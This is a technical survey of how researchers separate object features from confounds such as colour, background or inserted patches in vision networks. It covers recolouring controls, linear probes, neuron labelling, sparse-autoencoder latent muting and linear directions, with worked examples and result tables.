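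Changing an object's hue can also change its brightness. A common formula for greyscale brightness is 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 1. Pure yellow has a brightness of 0.89, pure red 0.30 and pure blue 0.11. Turning a yellow taxi blue by changing only its hue therefore makes it much darker, and a unit that responds to bright objects will seem to respond to yellow. Using several new colours, some brighter than the original and some darker, makes this error easier to detect. White and grey objects have no hue to change, so recolouring them requires a different edit.

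Recoloured objects can also look unnatural, especially along their edges. If a strawberry unit responds less to a blue strawberry, the cause could be the colour, the editing or the rarity of blue strawberries. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) avoids damage to texture by filling outline drawings of objects with typical or atypical colours, but these drawings are less realistic than photographs. For photographs, a useful control applies the same editing steps but changes the object only to a slightly different shade of its original colour. Any resulting change in activation comes mostly from the editing.

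*Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) measures how recolouring biomedical images changes models' answers, using repeated questions about the same image as a control. On one set of microscope images, two models' counts of cell nuclei mostly differed across six repeats of an identical grey image. Without the repeats, these would have looked like the clearest cases of sensitivity to colour. Recolouring added disagreement beyond that between repeats in only 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. A second test found an effect in two of the other combinations, so a negative result doesn't prove that colour is irrelevant. A network's activations usually don't vary between repeats, so for single units the control has to be a harmless edit to the image.

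### Typical colour in greyscale images

Bananas are usually yellow, so a network that recognises a banana in a greyscale photograph could represent something about yellow even though the image has no yellow pixels. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested this with photographs of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical colours. They converted the photographs to greyscale and then equalised the brightness histogram of each image, which spreads its pixels evenly between dark and light. Yellow things tend to come out lighter than blue ones in greyscale, and equalising makes brightness a weaker clue to the original colour.

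They passed the images through five image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, and trained a linear probe on the activations of each layer. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, here the ten colours. They tested every probe on kinds of object absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow.

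On greyscale images, probes in the best layer of each model named the typical colour for 40% to 44% of the objects. Always guessing white, the most common colour, would be right for 14%. Accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher on the original colour photographs. Brightness accounted for only a little of the greyscale accuracy. For four sizes of DINOv2, accuracy was 46% to 52% without the equalisation step and 42% to 48% with it.

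The greyscale conversion might have left some trace of the original colour. To check, Chen and colleagues applied the same processing to the recoloured objects in Visual CounterFact. Probes for each object's new colour scored close to the guessing baseline, while probes for its typical colour scored well above their own baseline. For a blue strawberry converted to greyscale, the activations carry information about red but little or none about blue. The set is small, so the probes could have missed a weak trace of the new colour.

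The colour information is also tied to object recognition. A second probe predicted which of 708 kinds of object was in each picture. In the later layers of four of the models, the colour probe's prediction matched the typical colour of the predicted object about 55% to 65% of the time, including cases where the predicted object was wrong. This rate was higher than the colour probe's accuracy, which suggests that the two probes make related errors. Object recognition doesn't fully explain the colour information, since in some models colour accuracy peaked in an earlier layer than object accuracy.

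So a greyscale control removes colour from the picture but not from the representation. To see how this affects a group contrast, imagine a unit D that responds to things that are typically red, whatever their colour in the picture:

| Unit | Red fire engine | Grey fire engine | Red car | Grey car | Grey strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mostly the vehicle) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B (mostly visible red) | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
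| C (red fire engines only) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (typically red things) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On the first four kinds of image, D has an object effect of 2 and a colour effect of 0, so it looks like a better fire-engine unit than A. Recolouring more images would not correct this impression, because it does not change the colour that kind of object typically has. The comparison also needs other typically red objects, such as the strawberry.

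Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for colour and greyscale images, each combining all the activations in a layer, and did not look for units like D. Their results therefore don't show that a unit for visible yellow becomes active when the network processes a grey banana. Training a probe on visible colour and then applying it to greyscale photographs would test this more directly. The probes may also rely on texture or material, since leaves tend to be green and bare metal grey. Chen and colleagues accept this, and treat such properties as part of how a model represents an object rather than as a confound. Successful decoding also doesn't show that a model uses the information.

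Other experiments support this. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) reports that a single linear operation on a model's features could colourise images, and that the results were accurate for things with unambiguous colours, such as grass, sky and skin. However, some of the colour may have come from the separate network that turned the features back into images.

Recolouring an object in a picture can also disturb a model's information about that object's typical colour. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, what colour objects such as strawberries usually are. The models were right 84% to 87% of the time when the picture showed the usual colour, but only 38% to 47% when it showed an altered one. These results are answers rather than activations, but they suggest that an edit meant to change only visible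 colour can also affect what a model reports about the object in general.

### Generated and edited images

Image generators can produce combinations of features that are hard to photograph. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which uses a language model to run experiments with such images on single neurons. It usually starts with the 15 ImageNet images that activate a neuron most, proposes an explanation, and writes code that generates or edits images to test it. In one case it added antelope horns to a horse. To test a colour explanation, it could generate the same vehicle in red and in blue.

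Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units in each of three networks. To score its descriptions, they had a language model write prompts for images that should activate the unit and for neutral images, then measured the activations. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions from a method that only labels a fixed set of images that most activate the unit, and often about as well as human experts' descriptions.

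This score is a weak test of whether a unit responds to an object or its colour. The neutral images can show something unrelated, such as a field of flowers for a unit that responds to masks. The labels "fire engine" and "red vehicle" would both lead to pictures of red fire engines, and both would score well for units A, B and C. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that MAIA needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. Small samples are likely to remain a problem in *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a MAIA agent to label sparse-autoencoder latents, with instructions to prefer one to three prompts or edits per step.

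The generator can also bring back the confound. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an agent, a successor to MAIA, that tests a model's outputs instead of its neurons. Their image generator almost always drew a man when the prompt was "a person wearing a tie". The agent still found that a tie detector relied on the presence of a man, but it needed more rounds when the generator had this bias. A generator that draws nearly all fire engines red would cause the same difficulty, unless the prompt names another colour and someone checks that the picture has it.

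Li and colleagues also built ten detectors that depend on two properties. Five respond only when both are present, much like unit C. One example is a detector for benches that are both wooden and on a beach. The agent identified both properties for four of these five. The other five respond when either property is present, and the agent identified both for only one of them. An agent modelled on MAIA failed on all ten. When the two properties are already known, no search is needed. Comparing images with both properties, each one alone, and neither shows whether a detector needs both or just one.

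Effects measured on generated images may be larger or smaller on real ones. For YOLOv8, an object detector, the average score for pedestrians was 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one in generated images, but 0.49 and 0.07 in photographs. For CLIP, a classroom's effect on the score for "teacher" shrank from 0.05 in generated images to 0.02 in photographs. The effects had the same direction in both kinds of image for all five concepts that Li and colleagues checked.

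### Suppressing a cue or setting cues in conflict

A red car's colour suggests "fire engine" but its shape suggests "car", so the two cues conflict. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a boat filled with the texture of a chair, and concluded that networks trained on ImageNet favour texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these textures also contained colour and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object.

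One study suppressed one cue at a time and divided the remaining accuracy by the accuracy on the original images. Greyscale removed colour, a smoothing filter reduced texture, and shuffling square patches disrupted shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy without colour, 80% with reduced texture and 28% with small patches shuffled. In a separate comparison, classifiers of medical images depended more on colour than classifiers of everyday photographs did. That dependence needn't be spurious, since colour can help with diagnosis.

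The 92% comes from a fairly easy test with 16 broad categories and mostly images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. In Rafegas and colleagues' greyscale test, which used ImageNet's finer categories, VGG-M kept only about 67% of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues caution that suppression is incomplete and can add artefacts. Their smoothing filter left about half the texture by their own measure, and shuffling patches creates new edges.

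Suppression can also miss reliance on a confound. Suppose a classifier relies on colour and uses shape only when an image has no colour. Removing colour would not lower its accuracy, because it would recognise greyscale fire engines perfectly by shape, but it would still label red cars as fire engines. Only images in which colour and object suggest different labels would reveal the mistake.

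## Do a network's units divide into object units and confound units?

In the fire-engine example, unit A responds mostly to the vehicle and unit B mostly to the colour. If most units in real networks were like these two, switching off the colour units would remove the confound without impairing recognition of the object. Studies of single neurons have found some units of each kind, but also many that respond to both. Researchers have since tried to separate these mixed responses with sparse autoencoders, with large gains in some networks and modest ones in others.

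### Neurons labelled by people

*Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) was an early large-scale attempt that relied on human judgement. It studied the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Singla and Feizi chose a "robust" version, trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because neurons in such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average activation on images assigned to that class by the neuron's weight for the class. They selected the five neurons with the highest products, which contribute most to the class score. Repeating this for 232 classes gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs.

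Crowd workers saw the five images that activated a neuron most among those the network had assigned to a class. Each image came with a heatmap showing where the activation came from and an altered version that exaggerated whatever the neuron responded to. The workers decided whether this was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair of class and neuron, and the neuron counted as spurious for that class if most of them chose a separate object or the background. This happened for 160 pairs, involving 93 classes. For space bar, miniskirt and seat belt, all five neurons were spurious.

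Five images are a small sample, so Singla and Feizi checked whether the labels held for more images. They took the 65 images of each class that activated the neuron most, and had workers compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs, most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. But all 65 images belong to the class and strongly activate the neuron, so they don't show how the neuron responds to the object without the cue, or to the cue without the object.

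The labels also depend on the cue being in a different part of the picture from the object. Red covers the fire engine, so the heatmaps for units A, B and C would all fall on the vehicle, and workers would probably label all three "main object". Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss cues that heatmaps and altered pictures can't show, such as gender and race.

They then tested whether ordinary networks depend on the highlighted regions by adding noise to those regions. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the images of drakes. This fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when noise was added to the region for any one of the spurious neurons, such as the one for water, but by at most 4.6 points for any one of the core neurons, such as the one for the bird's head. Averaged over classes, though, noise in spurious regions reduced the accuracy of each of four ordinary networks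 about as much as noise in core regions did.

### Combinations of neurons

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for not labelling single neurons. First, 1,000 classes share 2,048 neurons, so the same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another, even when the images look quite different. Second, the neurons with the highest average contributions to a class often respond to much the same images. For the class "hummingbird", the top five neurons responded to similar images, and none of them showed that the network also relied on bird feeders.

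A feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the hummingbird score for every image, while another adds 10 when there is a feeder and 0 when there isn't. The second neuron's average contribution is only 1.5, so it ranks below the first. Ranking by variance would put the feeder neuron first, because its contribution has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 × 10² = 12.75, while the other neuron's has a variance of 0.

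Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, separately for each class:

1. Multiply every activation in φ(x), the vector of next-to-last-layer activations, by its weight for class k. The products form a new vector, ψ_k(x), whose entries add up to the class score apart from a constant.
2. Subtract the average of ψ_k over the training images of class k, and find the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the remainder varies most. Each direction is at right angles to all the others.
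3. Compute the contribution of component l to the class score, α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩. Here ψ̄_k is the average and ⟨1, v_l⟩ is the sum of the entries of v_l.

The contributions of all components add up to the class score, again apart from a constant. Even when a component combines many neurons, its effect on the score is known exactly.

For each component, they also generated an image by starting from plain grey and increasing the component's contribution. They counted a component as spurious if this image showed mainly something other than the class object, the five training images with the highest contributions consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps for those five images lay mostly off the object. One researcher judged ten components for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. A second person then removed the doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious components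 in 233 classes.

Unlike Singla and Feizi, Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed the spurious feature without the object. Four networks classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, even when there were bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Such photographs supply one of the two minority groups that a group contrast needs. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph in their test set only if at least two of the four networks misclassified it, so the set shows that these errors occur but not how common they are.

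Ranking by variance can miss a confound that is present in nearly all images of a class. If every fire engine in the training set is red, redness hardly varies within the class, so the leading components are unlikely to represent it. The colour neuron's average contribution would still be high, so such a confound is easier to find with Singla and Feizi's ranking. The ranking of Neuhaus and colleagues makes it easier to find confounds present in a minority of the images.

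### The share of a heatmap inside the confound

Le and colleagues replaced the human judgement with a number, the neuron spurious score or s-score. It requires a mask for each image that marks the pixels of the confound. They used Grad-CAM, a common method for estimating which parts of a picture raise a given number inside a network, to draw a heatmap for each neuron, and then kept only its strongest region. The score of neuron i over N images is

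s_i = (1/N) Σ_j [ Σ (b_ij ⊙ m_j) / Σ b_ij ].

Here b_ij is 1 at the highlighted pixels of image j and 0 elsewhere, m_j is 1 at the pixels of the confound and 0 elsewhere, and the sums inside the square brackets run over pixels. If a neuron's heatmap highlights 200 pixels and 150 of them lie on a coloured patch, that image contributes 0.75.

In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, neurons in the next-to-last layer scored from 0 to 0.8, averaging 0.40. Neurons that scored above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch, and those below 0.2 consistently highlighted the lesion. Many neurons with scores in between highlighted the patch in some images and the lesion in others. A mid-range score can therefore belong to a neuron that responds to both, although Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of these scores may reflect the limits of heatmaps.

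To test the high scorers, they set the last-layer weights of all neurons above 0.7 to zero. They also tried this in combination with fitting a new last layer on balanced groups:

| ResNet-18 on ISIC | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Neurons above 0.7 pruned | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| New last layer | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
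| Pruned, then new last layer | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Pruning alone raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 40%. The gap in accuracy between malignant lesions with and without a patch shrank only from 20 percentage points to 19. If the pruned neurons had carried most of the patch's influence, the two accuracies should have become similar, so the result suggests that much of that influence passes through neurons with lower scores. Part of the remaining gap, however, may come from the odd look of inserted patches, which pruning wouldn't fix. Le and colleagues conclude that the score can find some critical neurons but not all of them.

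The vision transformers in the study showed a weaker division. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and exchanges information between them at every layer. For one of these networks, ViT-B/16, the average score was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, and no set of spurious neurons stood out. Yet its worst-group accuracy was 65% on Waterbirds, close to ResNet-50's 63%, and only 16% on ISIC.

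Le and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because heatmaps in transformers spread over the whole picture. This explanation fits ISIC, where the patch usually covers a small part of the image, but not Waterbirds. If the bird fills a quarter of the picture, an evenly spread heatmap would score about 0.75, because the other three quarters is background. An average of 0.14 means that the heatmaps lay mostly on the birds, or that some were empty and therefore scored 0.

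Another explanation is that information about the background reaches the squares that show the bird. Le and colleagues saw something like this on ISIC. In one layer of ViT-B/16, four of the twelve attention heads, the parts that move information between squares, strongly linked a square on the lesion to the coloured patch. A heatmap centred on the lesion could then hide a response to the patch. When Le and colleagues plotted the network's activations in two dimensions, images with the same confound also lay together regardless of class. The confound was present in the layer as a whole, even though few single neurons had high scores.

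### Where the heatmap falls and when the unit fires

The s-score measures where in an image a unit's activation comes from, while a group contrast measures in which images the activation is high, so the two can give different results. For example, Le and colleagues show a neuron whose heatmap followed the edge of a coloured patch. It got a low s-score because little of the heatmap lay inside the patch, but a group contrast would give it a large patch effect if it is active only when there is a patch.

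The opposite error is also possible. A neuron that responds to smooth round shapes could have a high s-score but no patch effect. Its heatmap may fall on the patch in images that have one and on the lesion in images that don't, while its activation stays the same.

Le and colleagues' sampling of ISIC images adds to this problem. They averaged over 50 training images, and an image without a patch contributes 0. A neuron can reach 0.8 only if at least 40 of the 50 images have a patch, and all training images with a patch are benign. The scores therefore come almost entirely from one group, benign images with a patch, and are little evidence of what the same neuron does when the patch is missing or the lesion is malignant.

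The location of a heatmap doesn't help with colour, since a mask of the red pixels and a mask of the fire engine are almost the same. For some other confounds, location helps more than a group contrast does. The coloured patches in ISIC come from a study of children, so photographs with and without patches may also differ in the patients' skin. A neuron that responds to children's skin would show a patch effect in a group contrast, but its heatmap would lie outside the patch. Using both measures can reveal such cases.

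A group contrast requires labels for the confound, but *NeuronTune* uses the network's own mistakes instead. For each class, it marks a neuron as biased if the neuron's median activation is higher on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. For instance, misclassified waterbirds are mostly on land, so a neuron that is more active for them than for other waterbirds probably responds to land.

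To apply this score to the fire-engine units, suppose that the classifier gets exactly the minority groups wrong and that each unit's activation is constant within a group. The misclassified images without a fire engine are then the ones that show red cars. Unit B has an activation of 2.0 for these and 0 for the other images without a fire engine, so it counts as biased. The vehicle unit A also counts as biased, because its activation for red cars is 0.2, which is still above 0. Unit C, which responds only to red fire engines, never counts as biased, because its activation is 0 for all images without a fire engine and lower for misclassified fire engines than for correctly classified ones. The size of the difference in activation separates A from B, but its sign does not, and neither detects C.

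The approach also works only if the network makes mistakes. Singla and Feizi rejected an earlier error-based score because a network can rely on a spurious feature and still classify every image correctly, in which case the score cannot detect the feature.

Barsbey and colleagues sorted the neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits using two indices, one for the class and one for the confound. They called a neuron "class-dominant" if its class index was higher and "bias-dominant" otherwise. When they trained with a high learning rate, the great majority of neurons that were class-dominant after about iteration 10 were still class-dominant at the end, while the bias-dominant ones were less stable. The balance can therefore shift during training, but a two-way split can't show how many neurons are mixed, because a neuron with nearly equal indices gets the same label as a pure one.

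### Sparse autoencoders

Switching off a neuron that responds to both patch and lesion removes both responses. Such neurons may exist because a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list h of latents, most of which are zero for any one image. Its decoder multiplies each active latent by its own fixed vector and adds up the results to get an approximation x̂ of the original activations.

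Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs by minimising

(1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + λ (1/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ |hᵢⱼ|,

where M is the number of images and hᵢⱼ is latent j for image i. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, charges for every bit of activation, so a latent stays at zero unless it improves the reconstruction enough to be worth the cost. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, and Ahsan and colleagues set it to 0.7. Other designs drop the penalty and instead allow only a fixed number of active latents.

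The loss contains no labels and no reference to objects or confounds. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one recognisable thing, and many examples support this, but the training does not guarantee it. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as the default way to extract concepts from both vision and language models. They add that real data has no ground truth for verifying the concepts.

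### Muting the latents that follow the confound

Ahsan and colleagues start from a classifier that has already learned the confound, and never change its weights. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the sparse autoencoder on the classifier's next-to-last-layer activations for the training images.
2. Take a small set of images with labels for the confound, and record each latent's activation for every image.
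3. Compute the Pearson correlation between each latent's activations and a list that has a 1 for images with the confound and a 0 for the others.
4. Set the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero.
5. Decode the remaining latents, and pass the result to the classifier's original last layer.

They compared this with two methods that also use group labels. One fits new last-layer weights on balanced groups, and the other, group subsampling, trains on the same number of images from each group. These are the worst-group accuracies with 25 and 200 labelled images per group. "Two groups" means only one class had confound labels.

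| Network and data | Labels per group | Original | Muting, four groups | Muting, two groups | New last layer | Group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 25 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 74.3% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 200 | 33.5% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 73.0% | 58.1% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 25 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 81.8% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 200 | 67.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.4% | 76.2% |
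| AlexNet, ISIC | 25 | 38.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 200 | 38.6% | 58.9% | 57.1% | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 25 | 20.2% | 41.2% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 53.1% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 200 | 20.2% | 50.3% | 47.4% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

Muting works very well for ResNet-50 with few labels. With 25 labels per group on ISIC, it also raises average accuracy from 71.6% to 83.0%. Muting needs less data than the other two methods because it uses the labelled images only to rank latents, while they use them to fit weights. With 100 images in total, the correlation between the patch and an unrelated latent has a standard error of about 0.1, so a latent that closely follows the patch is easy to spot.

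The results for AlexNet, an older network with far fewer layers, were weaker. On ISIC, muting was ahead with 25 or 50 labels per group and behind with 100 or 200. On Waterbirds, both alternatives beat muting at every number of labels, and group subsampling led by more than 20 percentage points at 200. The features for bird and background may be harder to separate in AlexNet's activations, or its autoencoder may have been worse, but the results don't show which.

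The tests used only 100 images per group. An accuracy of 75% on 100 images has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the small variation between repeated runs doesn't include this error. The rise from 33.5% to 74.9% is far too large to be chance, but the lead of 83.3% over 78.4% on Waterbirds could be due to chance.

Labels for two groups do nearly as well as labels for four. For ISIC, the two groups were benign lesions with and without a patch. For Waterbirds, they were a single kind of bird on both backgrounds, although the paper is inconsistent about which kind. Because all the labelled images belong to one class, a latent that responds only to the object does not differ systematically between the two groups, and a high correlation points to the confound. In the notation of the group contrast, this method uses one of the two colour differences, such as m(0,1) − m(0,0), and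 leaves out the other. It would miss a latent that responds to a patch only when the lesion is malignant.

The ranking seems to depend on the sign of the correlation. If the list has a 1 for water backgrounds, a latent for lakes has a high positive correlation and a latent for bamboo forests has a negative one, so only the lake latent would be muted. This matters little for ISIC, where the confound is a patch that is either present or absent. In Waterbirds, muting only that latent would leave the evidence from land backgrounds in place.

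### Level accuracy up to 70%

Ahsan and colleagues also varied the share of latents they muted. Accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed level until over 70% of the latents were muted. They take this plateau as evidence of a stable separation between shortcut and core features. They also see it as a practical advantage, because the exact percentage hardly matters.

A simpler explanation is that most latents have little effect on the classifier's answer. Many latents in a sparse autoencoder are rarely or never active, and many others represent things irrelevant to the task. When the labelled groups are equal in size, a latent unrelated to the confound is as likely to have a slightly negative correlation as a slightly positive one. In an autoencoder of the usual size, the top 70% therefore probably includes thousands of latents unrelated to the confound. Muting them without loss shows that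 the classifier doesn't need them, but not that the first 1% represented only the confound.

Muting the same number of latents chosen at random would help to settle this. If the accuracy of the worst group stayed low, the choice of latents would explain the gain. The paper reports no such control, and its main comparison has no result for activations that pass through the autoencoder with nothing muted. Some of the gain could therefore come from the reconstruction itself, which changes every activation slightly.

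*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses a control of this kind for neurons in language models. It compares the selected neurons with the same number of random neurons from each layer, and multiplies the activations of each set by 0, 1 or 2. It then tests whether setting the activations to zero significantly changes accuracy. For latents, the random set should also match the selected set in how often and how strongly the latents fire. Otherwise most of the random latents would be inactive, and setting them to zero would have no effect.

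The same paper warns that a selected set of units may not be unique. If two units are highly correlated, a selection method may choose only one, although both carry the same information. The paper treats it as a rough warning sign if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set. Applied to muting, this check would show whether duplicates of the muted latents are still active.

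It is also unclear whether a second autoencoder would contain the same latents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several on the same language models, with different random starting weights. In the five most affected models, on average 43 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another run. The cause was a single direction with extremely large activations, which each autoencoder divided differently among its latents. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, like the one Ahsan and colleagues used, largely avoided the problem, with 95% to 100% of their top 50 latents recurring. Ahsan and colleagues trained three autoencoders in each case and got similar accuracies, but didn't compare their latents.

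### Latents that merge object and confound

A latent can recur in every run and still mix two features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that this happens to features that tend to occur together when an autoencoder has the wrong number of active latents. An object and its confound tend to occur together. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, the correlation between kind of bird and background is 0.87.

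To see why merging helps, suppose a network represents "waterbird" and "water" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and the autoencoder has two latents. If both latents can be active at once, using one for each direction reconstructs every training image perfectly. If only one can be active per image, still using one latent for each direction loses one of the two features in each of the 1,037 images of waterbirds on water. Each loss adds a squared error of 1, so the total error is 1,037.

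The autoencoder can cut its error by 97% by turning the bird latent halfway towards water. This merged latent reproduces all 1,037 waterbirds on water exactly, and the remaining water latent reproduces the 185 landbirds on water. Only the 55 waterbirds on land have any error, ½ each or 27.5 in total. But the merged latent is now the only one that represents the bird, so muting it to remove the water would also remove the bird.

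An L1 penalty encourages merging even without a fixed limit. If all decoder vectors have length 1, representing a waterbird on water takes a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2 with separate latents but only √2 ≈ 1.41 with a merged one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect on artificial data for which they knew the true features. One experiment had five features, with an average of two present at a time and the first positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an average of two active latents recovered all five. They started a second autoencoder from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and each of the latents for the other four features took on a part of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents took on a negative part of the first feature.

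A larger test used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, but allowed the autoencoder only five active latents. The trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features, so choosing the autoencoder with the lower error would mean choosing the wrong latents. Allowing too many active latents (18) also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct, whereas allowing too few affected every latent.

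They propose a way to check the number of active latents without knowing the true features, which is to measure the average similarity in direction between all pairs of decoder vectors. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest when the number of active latents was right. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the number chosen this way also gave the best results when small sets of latents were used to predict known properties. They find that, by this measure, most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents.

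They did not test image networks, so it is unknown how far their finding applies to Ahsan and colleagues' work. The large gains for ResNet-50 show that muting 1% of the latents left enough information about the bird or lesion for good accuracy. This would be unlikely if every useful latent mixed object and confound. Merging may be one reason for the weaker results with AlexNet on Waterbirds. The autoencoders were trained on the confounded training images, so training them on images with a weaker link between object and confound might reduce merging.

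Group means can reveal a merged latent. The one in the example has a mean activation of 1.41 for waterbirds on water, 0.71 for waterbirds on land and 0 for landbirds on either background. Its bird effect is 1.06, its water effect 0.35 and its interaction 0.71. A ranking by correlation with water alone would list it as a weak water latent and would not show that it is also the bird latent.

### Choosing spurious latents automatically

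Two recent methods choose latents without confound labels for each image. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, work with CLIP, the model that matches images to text. The user supplies only a name for the confound, such as "male". CLIP itself then sorts the images into those that match the name and those that don't, and each latent gets the score

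(mean activation on matching images − mean activation on the others) × cos(decoder vector, CLIP's vector for the name).

The cosine is near 1 if the two vectors point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine lowers the score of latents that are more active on matching images for some other reason. This helps because the first factor is a plain difference that doesn't balance the images for other attributes. If men in the photographs rarely have blond hair, a latent for dark hair will also be more active on photographs of men.

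Yalavarthi and colleagues remove the directions of the chosen latents' decoder vectors from the reconstructed activations, rather than muting the latents. Muting removes only what each latent itself contributes, so other latents whose decoder vectors point partly the same way can still supply some of the confound. On photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the confound, worst-group accuracy rose from 78.9% to 83.5% for a smaller CLIP model and from 73.4% to 85.2% for a larger one. Barbalau, Paduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether a feature lies in the decoder's weights at all, and propose using the encoder's weights instead.

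Fel and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, choose latents for the chest X-rays in which every collapsed lung came with a drain. They used two different prompts. The "tube agent" rated latents only for tubes and similar lines, which requires someone to suspect the drain already. The "spurious agent" rated them for any cue other than evidence of the disease, and still found the drains. Latent 216, which activates along a drain across the lung, got 10 out of 10 from the tube agent and 9 from the spurious agent.

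Fel and colleagues then used the 24 latents chosen by the first agent and the 38 chosen by the second as substitute labels. For each of 600 X-rays, they averaged the standardised peak activations of the chosen latents. Separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, they compared the image model's activations on the 40% of images with the highest averages to those on the 40% with the lowest. As in a balanced contrast, this keeps the disease constant while the suspected confound varies. The differences agreed closely with the direction they had computed from real drain labels.

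They used these differences to train a classifier that relied less on the confound. Ordinary training had reached 33.3% on the worst group, and training on balanced groups 56.0%. Several versions of the method matched or exceeded the balanced result when they used the agents' latents. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so a figure of 56% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and small differences between versions mean little. The procedure also depended partly on drain labels, which Fel and colleagues had used to balance the 600 X-rays.

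For both agents, removing reliance on eight directions worked better than removing it on one. Fel and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Drains differ in side, course and position, and the agents' latents also cover other cues, such as lines and image borders.

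## Can the confound be treated as a direction, and how is it found?

A confound can affect many units in a layer so weakly that no single unit reveals it. Suppose red raises the activation of each of 100 units by 0.3 standard deviations, and the activations otherwise vary independently. Any one unit barely detects red, with an AUROC of 0.58, but the sum of all 100 activations has an AUROC of 0.98. Red raises the sum by 30 times the standard deviation of a single unit, while the sum's own standard deviation is only 10 times that of a single unit, because independent variations partly cancel. The mean sums for red and non-red images are therefore 3 standard deviations apart.

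### One direction across many units

A direction in activation space is a list of numbers, one for each unit. In this example, the number is 1 for each of the 100 units and 0 for the rest. An image's value along a direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the direction's number for that unit. Each image has one such value, so a direction has an object effect, a colour effect and an interaction, just as a unit does.

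According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent many properties in this way. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, write the activations for one patch of an image as

x = Sα + Dβ + c.

Each column of S is the direction of one property, such as sky or boat, and α lists how strongly each property is present. Dβ stands for everything else that varies, and c is a constant. If this model holds for red, turning any subject red adds the same vector to the activations.

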